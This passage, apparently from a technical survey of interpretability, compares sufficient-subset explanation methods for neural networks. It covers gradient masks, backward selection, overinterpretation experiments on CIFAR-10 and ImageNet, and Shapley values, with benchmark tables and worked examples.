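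Macdonald and colleagues tested the method on a network with 99% accuracy on MNIST and a larger network with 93.5% accuracy on STL-10, a collection of colour photographs. They ranked each image's pixels by weight, then started from a random image and replaced its pixels with the original ones, highest-ranked first. For each of 50 images per dataset, they averaged the distortion over many random starting images. They did the same for seven other methods, including LIME.

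On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest with their method. On STL-10 it did so only at first, while few pixels were in place, and other methods later reached lower distortions. A penalty on the total weight should produce this pattern, because it leaves most pixels with little weight and therefore in no useful order. The test also favours their method because it draws its random pixels from the same distribution that the optimization used.

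Each point on such a curve comes from an actual subset, so it gives an upper bound on $R(\epsilon)$, apart from sampling error. The curves also need no cut-off for rounding, since they use a ranking. They don't show how far these subsets are from the smallest ones.

The later paper *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) extends the framework to any differentiable model and applies it to images, audio and simulations of cities. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) drops the size penalty $\lambda$ and minimizes the distortion for a fixed total weight $k$, so the user chooses the size directly. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm moves at each step toward a corner of the allowed region, and here every corner is a subset of at most $k$ features. The result is a weighted average of such subsets, which need not be a subset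 itself.

### SEAMS, a mask method from 2026

*What Pixels Are Enough?* introduced the SEAMS method in July 2026. The output the method preserves can be the probability of a class or an internal representation of the image. In one photograph of a sundae, the network gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for "ice cream" converged on the white scoop, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" converged on the brown drizzle.

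SEAMS gives each pixel a positive number $a_i$ and computes the weights from these numbers and a budget $\alpha$:

$$m_i = \min(1,\; \alpha\, a_i / \bar{a}),$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average of the $a_i$. With four equal pixels and a budget of 0.25, each weight is 0.25. If one pixel holds the whole total, its weight is 1 and the others are 0. The average weight can't exceed the budget, so raising one pixel lowers the rest. The optimizer adjusts the numbers and the budget together, minimizing the squared change in the output plus $2\alpha$. According to the paper, the masks usually end up nearly binary, with only a narrow band of intermediate weights.

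SEAMS replaces the removed pixels with pixels from a blurred copy of the image, mixed with a small share of a heavily distorted copy. It also crops, rotates and recolours the masked image at random during the optimization, so the mask has to work on slightly altered versions too.

For class probabilities, the budgets averaged 1.7% over ten images on a small vision transformer. The masked images kept an average probability of 0.934 when a blurred copy filled the rest of the image, and 0.682 when plain grey did. Switching from blur to grey lowered the probability of "spaniel" in one image from 0.932 to 0.341, and that of "coucal", a bird, in another from 1.000 to 0.261. The paper treats the grey results as conservative because the optimization never used a grey fill. But for a user with a threshold of 0.7, these two masks are sufficient only with the blurred fill.

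The main benchmark keeps the top 10% of pixels and fills in the others by interpolating from their neighbours and adding noise. The table gives the average probability of the original class on two vision transformers.

| Method | Kind | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | gradient mask | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| DAVE | attribution | 56.4% | 58.9% |
| Integrated gradients | attribution | 51.0% | 49.6% |
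| iGOS++ | gradient mask | 42.8% | 45.1% |
| Extremal Perturbations | gradient mask | 23.7% | 26.2% |

SEAMS has a clear lead, but the two older mask methods did worse than integrated gradients, so optimizing a mask is not enough to beat an attribution. The fill also makes the test easier, because scattered pixels give the interpolation values to work from throughout the image. In a separate check on 100 images with a smaller transformer, a random tenth of the pixels kept 51.6% of the probability, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS. The gap was wider on a convolutional network, where random pixels kept 43.9% and SEAMS kept 67.7%.

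A benchmark that keeps 10% of the pixels is a poor test of masks that cover 1% or 2% of the image. Most of the pixels it keeps have very small weights, and their order affects the score more than the mask itself does. This may be why a run of 50 steps scored 79.6% on 100 images and a run of 500 steps only 73.1%. The paper gives a similar explanation, that a longer run makes the mask sparser and so ranks fewer pixels.

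### Speed, scale and smooth regions

Macdonald and colleagues base their case for relaxation on the hardness theorems from their work with Wäldchen, which justify using a heuristic, and neural networks already support gradient descent as one. *What Pixels Are Enough?* also uses soft weights to avoid a combinatorial problem, and reports that this produces compact, coherent regions at full resolution.

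In its benchmark on 50,176-pixel images, SEAMS used 6,000 forward and backward passes per image, while BackSelect would need about 1.26 billion model runs. The SEAMS passes took 49 seconds per image on one graphics card. Reducing SEAMS to fifty steps cut this to 4.9 seconds, but integrated gradients took only 1.2 seconds.

Much of this reduction in computation comes from the gradient, not the soft weights. Batched Gradient SIS, which removes whole pixels, would need only 502 gradient computations for the same image at 100 pixels per round. Continuous weights make it easier to favour a readable shape. Researchers often penalize differences between neighbouring weights so that the mask forms smooth patches instead of scattered dots. The smoothness then comes partly from the penalty, and a patch can include pixels that the network doesn't need.

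### What rounding does to a tie

The committee that approves a proposal with two of three votes shows what can go wrong. Let the score be the number of "yes" votes, with a threshold of 2 and a baseline of 0. With weights, the score becomes $m_1 + m_2 + m_3$. At a price of $\lambda = 0.5$, the first objective is

$$0.5\,(m_1 + m_2 + m_3) + \max(0,\; 2 - m_1 - m_2 - m_3).$$

If all the weights start at 1, the score is above the threshold, so descent lowers the three weights equally until they add up to 2, at 2/3 each. A cut-off of 0.5 then keeps all three votes, one more than needed, and a cut-off of 0.7 keeps none. No cut-off keeps exactly two, because the weights are equal.

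The optimizer's result of 2/3 each is optimal. Its objective is 1.0, the same as for each of the three correct pairs and every other mask whose weights add up to 2. These masks form a triangle with the correct pairs at its corners and the optimizer's result at its centre. The centre is also the average of the three pairs, which the Frank–Wolfe version could return for $k = 2$.

Unequal starting weights can give a usable answer. From 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, descent adds about 0.07 to each weight, and a cut-off of 0.5 then keeps votes 1 and 2. The starting weights determine the answer, much as the traversal order does in a deletion pass. With this cut-off, points in three quarters of the triangle's area round to a correct pair, and points in the remaining quarter round to all three votes.

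### Inputs that no subset produces

A partly kept feature can take a value that is neither the original nor the baseline. For example, a white pixel on a black baseline becomes grey, and a network may respond to grey differently than to white or black. The soft mask's score is then not evidence about any subset.

Replacing the fixed baseline with random noise doesn't solve this. In the rate-distortion version, suppose the noise has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With a weight of 0.5, a white pixel of value 1 gets a mean of 0.6, a black one gets 0.1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.15. The means differ by more than three standard deviations, so the network can still tell the pixels apart almost every time. A weight of 0.5 therefore keeps nearly all of the pixel's information while adding only half as much to the mask's size as a weight of 1, which no subset can do.

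*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a soft mask to the columns of tabular data. The method explains a model's behaviour on a whole region of inputs, so one mask serves many predictions. It learns the region's boundary and the mask together, and after training it keeps the columns whose weight exceeds 0.5.

During training, the method mixes pairs of examples. A column with a weight of 0.5 takes the average of its values in the two examples, so a yes/no column can become 0.5, a value that no real example has. The cut-off at the end also changes the boundary, because the boundary formula multiplies each column's linear coefficient by the square root of its weight. A column with a weight of 0.49 keeps 70% of its coefficient during training and loses all of it at the cut-off, while a column with a weight of 0.51 goes from 71%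 to 100%.

The final explanations scored well on four datasets, from 0.750 to 0.988. The score is the share of inputs inside the region that get the target output, multiplied by the share of inputs outside it that don't. But the main experiments use only a cut-off of 0.5 and don't compare the soft mask with the rounded one, so they don't show how much rounding worsens the explanations. The effect is small if most weights end near 0 or 1.

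### Local optima and restarts

Gradient descent stops where no small change in the weights improves the objective, so Macdonald and colleagues claim only to find a stationary point. A much better mask may exist elsewhere, and the result does not show whether one does. A subset from BackSelect may also be far from the minimum, but it is at least one-step minimal.

Running the optimization again from a different start may produce a different mask. *What Pixels Are Enough?* ran SEAMS with five random seeds on each image. For class probabilities on the small transformer, the rounded masks from two seeds overlapped by 0.617, measured as shared pixels divided by all the pixels in either mask. If the two masks are the same size, about a quarter of the pixels in each are missing from the other. Masks from two different architectures overlapped by only 0.127, so variation between seeds explains a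 small part of the difference between architectures.

This agreement is weaker evidence for a unique answer than it may seem. The published algorithm starts every run from the same uniform mask, so the seeds apparently change only the random distortions applied during optimization. Five runs with the same starting point can easily produce similar masks even if a very different mask would work as well.

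The paper's examples suggest that such alternatives exist. In 14 photographs with several objects of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries, the mask concentrated on one or a few of them. As with the seals in Dabkowski and Gal's photograph, one object may be enough, but the mask does not show that the others would have worked equally well.

### Testing the rounded subset

The simplest fix is to run the model on the rounded subset. If the score falls short, the user can lower the cut-off and try again. A more systematic fix is to pass the ranking by weight to FindSIS, as Carter and colleagues did with attributions. In the committee example, this produces a correct pair however the program breaks the tie. This method takes at most $p$ runs of the model.

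The subset then has masked sufficiency, and repeated deletion passes can make it one-step minimal. If the gradient mask has narrowed 50,176 pixels to 800, one pass takes 800 runs.

### Random gates

Another fix is to avoid partly masked features during optimization. Each feature gets a gate that is open with probability $m_i$ and closed otherwise, and the objective uses the average score over the resulting random subsets. Each feature in the model's input is then fully present or fully absent, or nearly so in practical versions, which smooth the gates slightly so that a gradient exists.

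With independent gates, the average score is linear in each probability when the others stay fixed. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore move to 0 or 1 without making the objective worse, so at least one of the best solutions is always an actual subset.

In the committee example, let the score be 1 if the proposal passes and 0 if it doesn't, and let the penalty be 0.2 per open gate. A pair scores 1 with a total penalty of 0.4, so the second objective is −0.6. Exact gradient descent from three open gates keeps their probabilities equal and stops at 0.887 each, where the objective is a worse −0.43. But this point is unstable, so once random sampling pushes one probability above another, the difference grows and the gates move toward a pair.

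Gradient descent on the gates can still get stuck in a local optimum. In the a-b-c example, with a penalty of 0.1 per open gate, closing any one gate when all three are open lowers the average score by at least 0.35. Descent from that point therefore keeps all three features, as one-at-a-time deletion does, with an objective of −0.65, although {a} alone gives −0.8. Descent that starts with all the gates closed reaches {a}.

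### Gradients as a guide, and networks that explain themselves

A method can also keep the search discrete and use gradients only to decide what to try next. Batched Gradient SIS uses them to choose the order in which it removes features. Taylor Search, one of the methods in the comparison below, starts with a random subset and uses the gradient to choose one removed feature to bring back and one kept feature to drop. It then scores the new subset by running the model on it, so a poor choice of swap can't make the score inaccurate.

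A more radical approach is to train the network to output a concise sufficient subset itself, as Bassan, Eliav and Gur do in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025). This moves computation from each explanation to training, so it suits a developer who is about to build a model and expects to explain many predictions. It doesn't explain an existing network, because the retrained network may decide differently. Like a rounded mask, the subset also has to be tested for sufficiency before anyone relies on it.

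### A comparison at equal compute

Most evaluations of gradient masks compare them with attributions, but Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared gradient-based methods with discrete search. They gave each method the same amount of computation, typically 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. They explained predictions by BERT, then a standard language model, on 500 test examples from each of several text classification datasets.

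Each method chose which words or word pieces to keep when it could keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them. The score is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on the kept part, in percentage points and averaged over the four sizes. Lower is better, and a negative score means the model was more confident on the kept part than on the full text.

Their Gradient Search is a gate method. It adjusts a vector by gradient descent, but each step tests a discrete subset sampled from the current probabilities. Random Search draws random subsets of the allowed size and returns the best. Parallel Local Search runs ten searches. Each starts with a random subset, tries small changes it hasn't tried before, and accepts a change only if it improves the score.

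| Method | SNLI | BoolQ | Evidence Inference | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Local Search | −1.65 | −1.17 | −20.76 | −2.04 | −10.17 |
| Random Search | −1.54 | −0.58 | −17.05 | −1.51 | −7.42 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 2.15 | −16.07 | −0.24 | −5.20 |
| Gradient Search | 17.55 | 5.12 | −10.57 | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| Taylor Search | 6.91 | 6.01 | −4.55 | 4.17 | 7.54 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 11.98 | 7.08 | 6.19 | 5.40 |
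| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 20.78 | 1.22 | 9.72 | 13.19 |

Random Search beat both gradient-guided searches on all five datasets. Parallel Local Search was the best throughout, though on SNLI its lead over random guessing was only 0.11 points. Of the two gradient-guided methods, Taylor Search was better on SNLI and Gradient Search was better on the other four datasets.

Hase and colleagues repeated the test on models that they had also trained on texts with most of the words removed. They were concerned that an ordinary model has not been trained on such inputs, so its confidence on them depends partly on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights. The extra training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. Random Search again beat Gradient Search and Taylor Search on every dataset.

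The extra training also meant that some subsets no longer appeared sufficient. On SNLI, Random Search's score rose from −1.54 to 15.38. Hase and colleagues conclude that the metric is easier to satisfy when masked inputs are unfamiliar, because a search can then more readily find a subset that pushes the confidence to an extreme. This affects any method that optimizes a masked score, whether it searches subsets or adjusts mask weights.

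The result is strong evidence against assuming that gradients improve a search, but it doesn't transfer directly to images. A short text has few enough words that 1,000 random subsets can include a good one, but the same number of random subsets is much less likely to include a compact region among 50,176 pixels. The search methods could also choose a different subset for each allowed size, whereas LIME and integrated gradients had to use one ranking for all four sizes. Gradient Search is also only one design, with its own settings, and it doesn't use a smooth image mask of the kind Fong and Vedaldi proposed.

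*What Pixels Are Enough?* compares SEAMS with attributions and other masks, and *DD-CAM* compares its discrete search with class activation maps. Neither of these more recent image evaluations tests a gradient mask against a discrete search over the same features.

### Guarantees, cost and ties

The table compares the basic form of each method. Its compute figures come from experiments on different networks and hardware, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

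| | Backward selection | Verified deletion | Gradient mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Masked, for one baseline | Worst-case, over a stated domain | None until someone tests the rounded subset |
| Minimality | One-step minimal | Subset-minimal if the verifier decides every query | None |
| Cost per explanation | $p(p+1)/2$ model runs, or 307,720 for an MNIST digit | Up to $p$ verifier queries, from under a second on tiny networks to hours on larger ones | Hundreds to thousands of forward and backward passes, with no fixed dependence on $p$ |
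| Ties between valid answers | The removal order and the program's tie-breaking rule pick one; repeated runs add disjoint subsets | The traversal order picks one; small models allow a complete list | The weights may spread over several answers, or the starting mask and random seed pick one |

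## Whether a small sufficient subset tells a person anything

Suppose a network labels a photograph "pizza", and a search finds a small group of pixels that keeps the label when we mask everything else. This shows only how the network labels one masked image. A person who looks at the pixels usually also concludes that the network relied on them to classify the original photograph, and that what they show, such as melted cheese, is the reason for the label and would produce it in other photographs.

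Carter and colleagues (2019) infer reliance from sufficiency when they state that a decision "can be unequivocally attributed to the SIS-collection". Readers may infer even more. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) describes a common causal reading of highlighted words, that changing them should affect the model more than changing other words. Sufficiency doesn't imply this, since the vote left out of the committee's sufficient subset matters as much as the two in it.

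### A sufficient subset that the model didn't use

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) studies simple rule-based models, where anyone can check what the model does. One rates a beer's taste from a review. It attaches each word of praise or criticism to the nearest word that names an aspect of the beer, then returns the score for taste.

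One review reads "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." The first "amazing" describes the taste and the second describes the smell, so only the first affects the taste score. Masking everything except "Tastes" and the second "amazing" removes the word "smell", so the second "amazing" now describes the taste and the score stays the same. This pair of words has masked sufficiency, and neither word is enough alone, even though the second "amazing" did not affect the taste score in the full review.

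Masking created the connection between the two words. Worst-case sufficiency would exclude this pair, because replacing the first "amazing" with "horrible" makes the taste score negative. We can't read a trained network's rules to find out whether a subset is this kind of accident, so we need evidence from experiments.

### Pixels that keep 99% confidence

Carter, Jain and colleagues searched for sufficient subsets in three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16). With a threshold of 0.99, the subsets contained on average between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels. Most look like scattered coloured dots. The researchers call this overinterpretation, which they define as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

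Four participants tried to sort 100 images into ten classes. The networks had classified all of these images correctly with at least 99% confidence. Each image appeared with only 5%, 30% or 50% of its pixels, chosen by backward selection. The participants picked the right class for 19.2% of the images at the 5% level, 40.0% at 30% and 68.2% at 50%. In an earlier test, human accuracy on whole CIFAR-10 images was roughly 94%. The networks' accuracy on 5% subsets of the test images was between 92% and 95%, almost the same as on whole images.

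The gap is much too large to depend on who took part, even with only four participants. However, they saw no images with randomly chosen pixels, so the test doesn't show whether the selected pixels are harder to recognise than a random 5%. The networks' high accuracy is less surprising than it looks, because backward selection keeps the pixels that give the highest score for the class the network already predicted. On average, the networks were 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident on the subsets than on the whole images.

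On ImageNet, the subsets are larger and a person can sometimes interpret them. For a giant panda, the subset includes bamboo, and for a traffic light, it consists of sky. For a pizza, it follows the edge of the plate and the table around it, and Carter, Jain and colleagues suggest that the network might do badly on pictures of other round objects on tables. The subset is useful here because it gives a person a hypothesis they could test with photographs of other food on plates.

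They also conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, because many of the subsets lie along the borders of ImageNet images. This evidence is weaker, since the concentration at the borders may come partly from the search method. They found those subsets with Batched Gradient SIS, the faster method, which uses gradients to choose pixels and removes them in blocks. On CIFAR-10, the single-pixel version of this method also favoured the edges, but exhaustive selection produced a different pattern on the same networks.

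### Questions cut down to one word

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar result for text earlier. It introduced input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that seems least important and stops before the model's prediction changes. The method estimates importance from the gradient and uses beam search to try several deletions at each step and find the shortest remaining text.

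They applied input reduction to three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question from a passage of text. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. In SNLI, it decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They shortened only the question or hypothesis, to an average of 2.27 words for SQuAD, 2.30 for VQA and 1.50 for SNLI. One SQuAD model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" remained, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

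Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The last column of the table shows the workers' accuracy on reduced examples from a retrained model that is described below.

| Task | Original | Reduced | Reduced, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (word-overlap score) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 51.85% |
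| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 32.37% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.50% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 63.90% |

When workers compared a reduced example with a randomly shortened one of the same length, their preferences were close to even on most tasks.

The word "did" is sufficient only together with the passage, which the model still had in full. Given the passage, the model needed almost nothing from the question. In another example, the passage gives the practice sites of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and input reduction deletes "Broncos" first. A reader can no longer tell which team the question is about, but the model still gives the Broncos' practice site with about the same confidence. Unlike "did", this shortened question is only one word away from a normal one,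 so it is fairly good evidence that the team's name mattered little in the original question as well.

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence. Standard training rewards a model for high confidence in the right answer but never shows it questions that have no answer. So they trained the models further, keeping the usual objective on normal examples and rewarding uncertainty on reduced ones. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed. The average reduced question in SQuAD grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and the question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". Extra training on randomly shortened examples did not produce this improvement.

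People understood the new reduced examples better on most tasks. So two models with the same accuracy on complete inputs can have very different sufficient subsets, because the subsets depend partly on how a model treats fragments.

### Is the fault in the model or the search?

Carter, Jain and colleagues blame the networks and the benchmarks. They think CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people, and that networks trained only for accuracy learn to use them.

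The opposing view is that the search produces the strange results. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) object in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that masked inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, so the model's outputs on them may be unreliable. Hase and colleagues' tests on text suggest that a search can exploit this weakness, and backward selection chooses among hundreds of thousands of masked versions of each CIFAR-10 image.

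The subsets transfer poorly between networks, and both views can explain this. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from different initial weights, reached only 25.8%, ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 reached 27.5%. Carter, Jain and colleagues infer that many different patterns can support accurate classification and that each network learns its own. A critic can reply that each network responds to nearly empty images in its own arbitrary way. On either view, the subsets describe one trained network and are a poor guide to what is sufficient for others.

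Feng and colleagues' reduced hypotheses transferred much better. A different SNLI model gave the same prediction for 81.3% of them. However, SNLI has only three possible answers, and the second model also saw the full premise.

Overconfidence on ordinary images explains only part of the result. Carter, Jain and colleagues recalibrated the networks so that their confidence better matched their accuracy. The average subset for ResNet18 then grew from 2.53% to 3.54% of the image, still far too little for a person to recognise. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a network can be well calibrated on whole images and still overconfident on masked ones.

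### Retraining on the selected pixels

To test whether the pixels contained a real signal, Carter, Jain and colleagues kept the 5% that survived backward selection longest in each training and test image and masked the rest. They then trained new networks on the masked training images with their true labels. The table compares these networks' accuracy on the masked test images, in percent, with that of networks trained and tested on whole images or on random pixels.

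| Pixels | Selecting network's accuracy | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% selected by ResNet20 | 92.48 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| 5% selected by ResNet18 | 94.76 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| 5% selected by VGG16 | 93.27 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |
| 5% at random | – | 50.25 | 51.27 | 53.66 |
| Whole image | – | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |

This partly answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs. The new networks were trained on masked images, so these images were familiar to them, and what they learned also worked on test images. The selected subsets must therefore carry information about the class, and the comparison with random pixels shows that a random 5% carries less. However, the experiment doesn't show that the original network used this information when it classified whole images, because the retrained networks are different networks.

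Sufficiency also doesn't show whether the information comes from the features' values or from the choice of features. Jethani and colleagues show that the choice itself can reveal the class. They studied methods that train a selector, which picks features, together with a predictor, which receives only the picked features. One such method, L2X, classified MNIST digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. The selector can identify the digit from the whole image and then pick a different pixel for each class. The predictor only has to learn which pixel corresponds to which class, and the pixel can be a black one in the background.

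The original networks in Carter, Jain and colleagues' experiment can't have learned such a code, because they were never trained together with the selection procedure. The retrained networks can learn one, because backward selection uses the whole image and the original network's predicted class, even for test images. The choice of pixels may therefore reveal that prediction, and Jethani and colleagues warn that a model retrained on selected features can learn to read it. The comparison with random pixels doesn't rule this out, because a random choice can't reveal a prediction.

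The table fits this explanation. Within each row of selected pixels, the three new networks have almost the same accuracy, close to that of the network that selected the pixels. ResNet20 reaches 94.88% on pixels selected by ResNet18, more than the 92.52% it reaches on whole images. ResNet18 reaches only 92.53% on pixels selected by ResNet20, although it is much better on whole images. A weaker network is unlikely to improve by losing 95% of each image unless the selection conveys the stronger network's prediction. Carter, Jain and colleagues instead interpret the same figures as evidence of a valid signal that any architecture can use.

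Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, state precisely when a selection gives away extra information. Let $e(x)$ be the subset that a method selects for input $x$, and let $y$ be the class. The method is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

$$\Pr[\,y \mid \text{values in } S,\; e(x) = S\,] \ne \Pr[\,y \mid \text{values in } S\,].$$

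In other words, knowing that the method chose $S$ changes the prediction even for someone who already knows the values in $S$. One of their examples has two signals and a switch, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The class has a 0.9 probability of matching the left signal if the switch is 1, or the right signal if the switch is 0. Suppose a method always selects the signal that matters and leaves out the switch. If we know only that the left signal is 1, the probability of class 1 is 0.7. If we also know that the method selected the left signal, the switch must be 1 and the probability rises to 0.9. A person who sees only the selected signal doesn't learn that the switch matters.

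Masked sufficiency can hide a switch in the same way if the switch's value equals the baseline. Suppose a model outputs the right signal when the switch is 0 and the left signal when it is 1. The baseline is 0, and in this input the switch is 0, the left signal is 0 and the right signal is 1. The right signal is then sufficient by itself, because masking the switch leaves it at 0. A subset with worst-case sufficiency has to include the switch, because changing it to 1 would make the model output the left signal, which is 0.

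Jethani and colleagues propose a test called EVAL-X, which trains a model on randomly chosen features and evaluates it on the selected ones. Because the training features are random, the model can't learn a code from them. On the single pixels chosen by L2X, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as chance. The corresponding test for CIFAR-10 would train a network on random pixels and test it on those from backward selection. Carter, Jain and colleagues tested such networks only on random pixels and whole images, so their results can't distinguish a signal in the pixels themselves from one in the choice of pixels.

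Encoded explanations can also fool EVAL-X. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructed some for film reviews that reached up to 83.7% accuracy with only ten tokens. Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible explanation under EVAL-X never encodes, but an encoding explanation can still beat a non-encoding one when both must be short. They suggest subtracting a penalty that measures how much the choice of features reveals about the class.

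The ImageNet experiment is less informative about selected pixels than the one on CIFAR-10, because a random tenth of an ImageNet photograph evidently contains much of the information needed to classify it. An Inception v3 network trained on 10% of the pixels, chosen by Batched Gradient SIS, reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for whole images and 64.5% for a random 10% of pixels. When a prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses, random pixels gave higher accuracy than selected ones (85.4% compared with 83.7%).

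### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter, Jain and colleagues found two ways to make sufficient subsets larger. The first is to average the outputs of several networks in an ensemble. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks had larger subsets than the individual networks, and it reached 96.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.17% for one network. The larger subsets would make sense if each network responds to different pixels, because the ensemble would then need the pixels that several networks respond to in order to be confident.

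The second is input dropout, which masks a random 20% of the pixels in every image during training and testing. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but rose by 5.3 to 6.3 points on a version with blur, noise and other distortions. The subsets also grew, perhaps simply because a few selected pixels are less likely to produce high confidence in networks trained with missing pixels. That explanation also fits the critics' view.

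Carter, Jain and colleagues conclude that ensembling and input dropout both reduce overinterpretation, because people recognised images more easily when they saw more pixels. But showing more of an image helps people whichever pixels we add. The participants never saw subsets from ensembles or from networks with input dropout, so it is unclear whether those subsets were more meaningful or just bigger.

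The size of a subset can be informative even when nobody can recognise what the subset shows. For all three networks and at every threshold tested, misclassified images had smaller subsets on average than correctly classified ones. This was true even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which would normally make their subsets larger. A very small subset may therefore be a reason to check a prediction.

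### Readable or faithful

Carter, Jain and colleagues argue that if a network can decide from meaningless dots, a faithful explanation should show those dots. An explanation method that favours what people expect to see may make them think the network works as intended.

A serious problem with smooth gradient masks is that they can hide which pixels the network depends on. Jethani and colleagues note that people generally find smooth regions easier to interpret than separate pixels, but a smoothness penalty rules out scattered dots whether or not the network responds to them. A mask covering a dog's face looks the same whether the network depends on the face or on only 25 pixels that happen to lie within it.

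An unconstrained search avoids this human expectation but has its own bias towards whatever produces high scores on masked images. The scattered pixels it selects show what the network can respond to, which may differ from what it uses in a whole photograph. Verified explanations don't depend on a single masked image, but they often contain hundreds of pixels and are hardly easier to read.

Running both kinds of search can help. If a smooth patch and a much smaller set of scattered pixels both reach the threshold, the network needs less than the patch, and the patch's recognisable content is weak evidence about the reason for the decision. If the smallest subset found is a recognisable part of the object, the usual interpretation is more plausible, though the search may have missed a smaller subset.

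Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to rank four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random subsets to prevent encoding, had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. All four methods had at least 73% accuracy with their own predictors, so accuracy alone didn't reveal the difference. But, as in the comparison with known DNA motifs, methods rank higher if they select what an expert would look at, whether or not the network used it.

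The students who used structured attention graphs predicted how a network would respond to partly covered photographs, a task closer to what sufficient subsets can show. Their better scores don't show that they understood how the network classified whole photographs.

### Shapley values as a different target

Even when a model's rules are known, people can disagree about what a correct explanation should contain. Camburu and colleagues compare minimal sufficient subsets with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total gain fairly among the players. Here the players are the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when we add it, over all the orders in which we could add the features:

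$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1, \dots, p\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\bigr].$$

One of their models scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the score is 0.7 and the minimal sufficient subset is {nice}.

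The Shapley values also give credit to "good". Adding "nice" raises the score by 0.7 if it comes first but by only 0.1 if it comes after "good", so its value is the average, 0.4. Adding "good" raises the score by 0.6 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes after "nice", so its value is 0.3. Both explanations describe the model correctly. The subset shows what is enough for this score, while the Shapley values also reflect what the model would do if "nice" were missing.

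The two explanations differ even more for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good". The minimal sufficient subset is {very, good}, even though "nice" has a higher Shapley value (0.367) than "very" (0.116). A test that uses one kind of explanation as the ground truth would therefore penalise a method that correctly finds the other.

Sufficient subsets and Shapley values sometimes both leave out something important. One model adds up the scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste. In one review, a good smell and a bad taste cancel out exactly, so the amazing appearance is sufficient by itself. The subset doesn't show that the model also used the smell and taste. The Shapley values include them but don't make clear that they cancel. Camburu and colleagues suggest showing both explanations, so that a reader can see that the smell and taste influence the score even though the appearance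 alone is enough to produce it.
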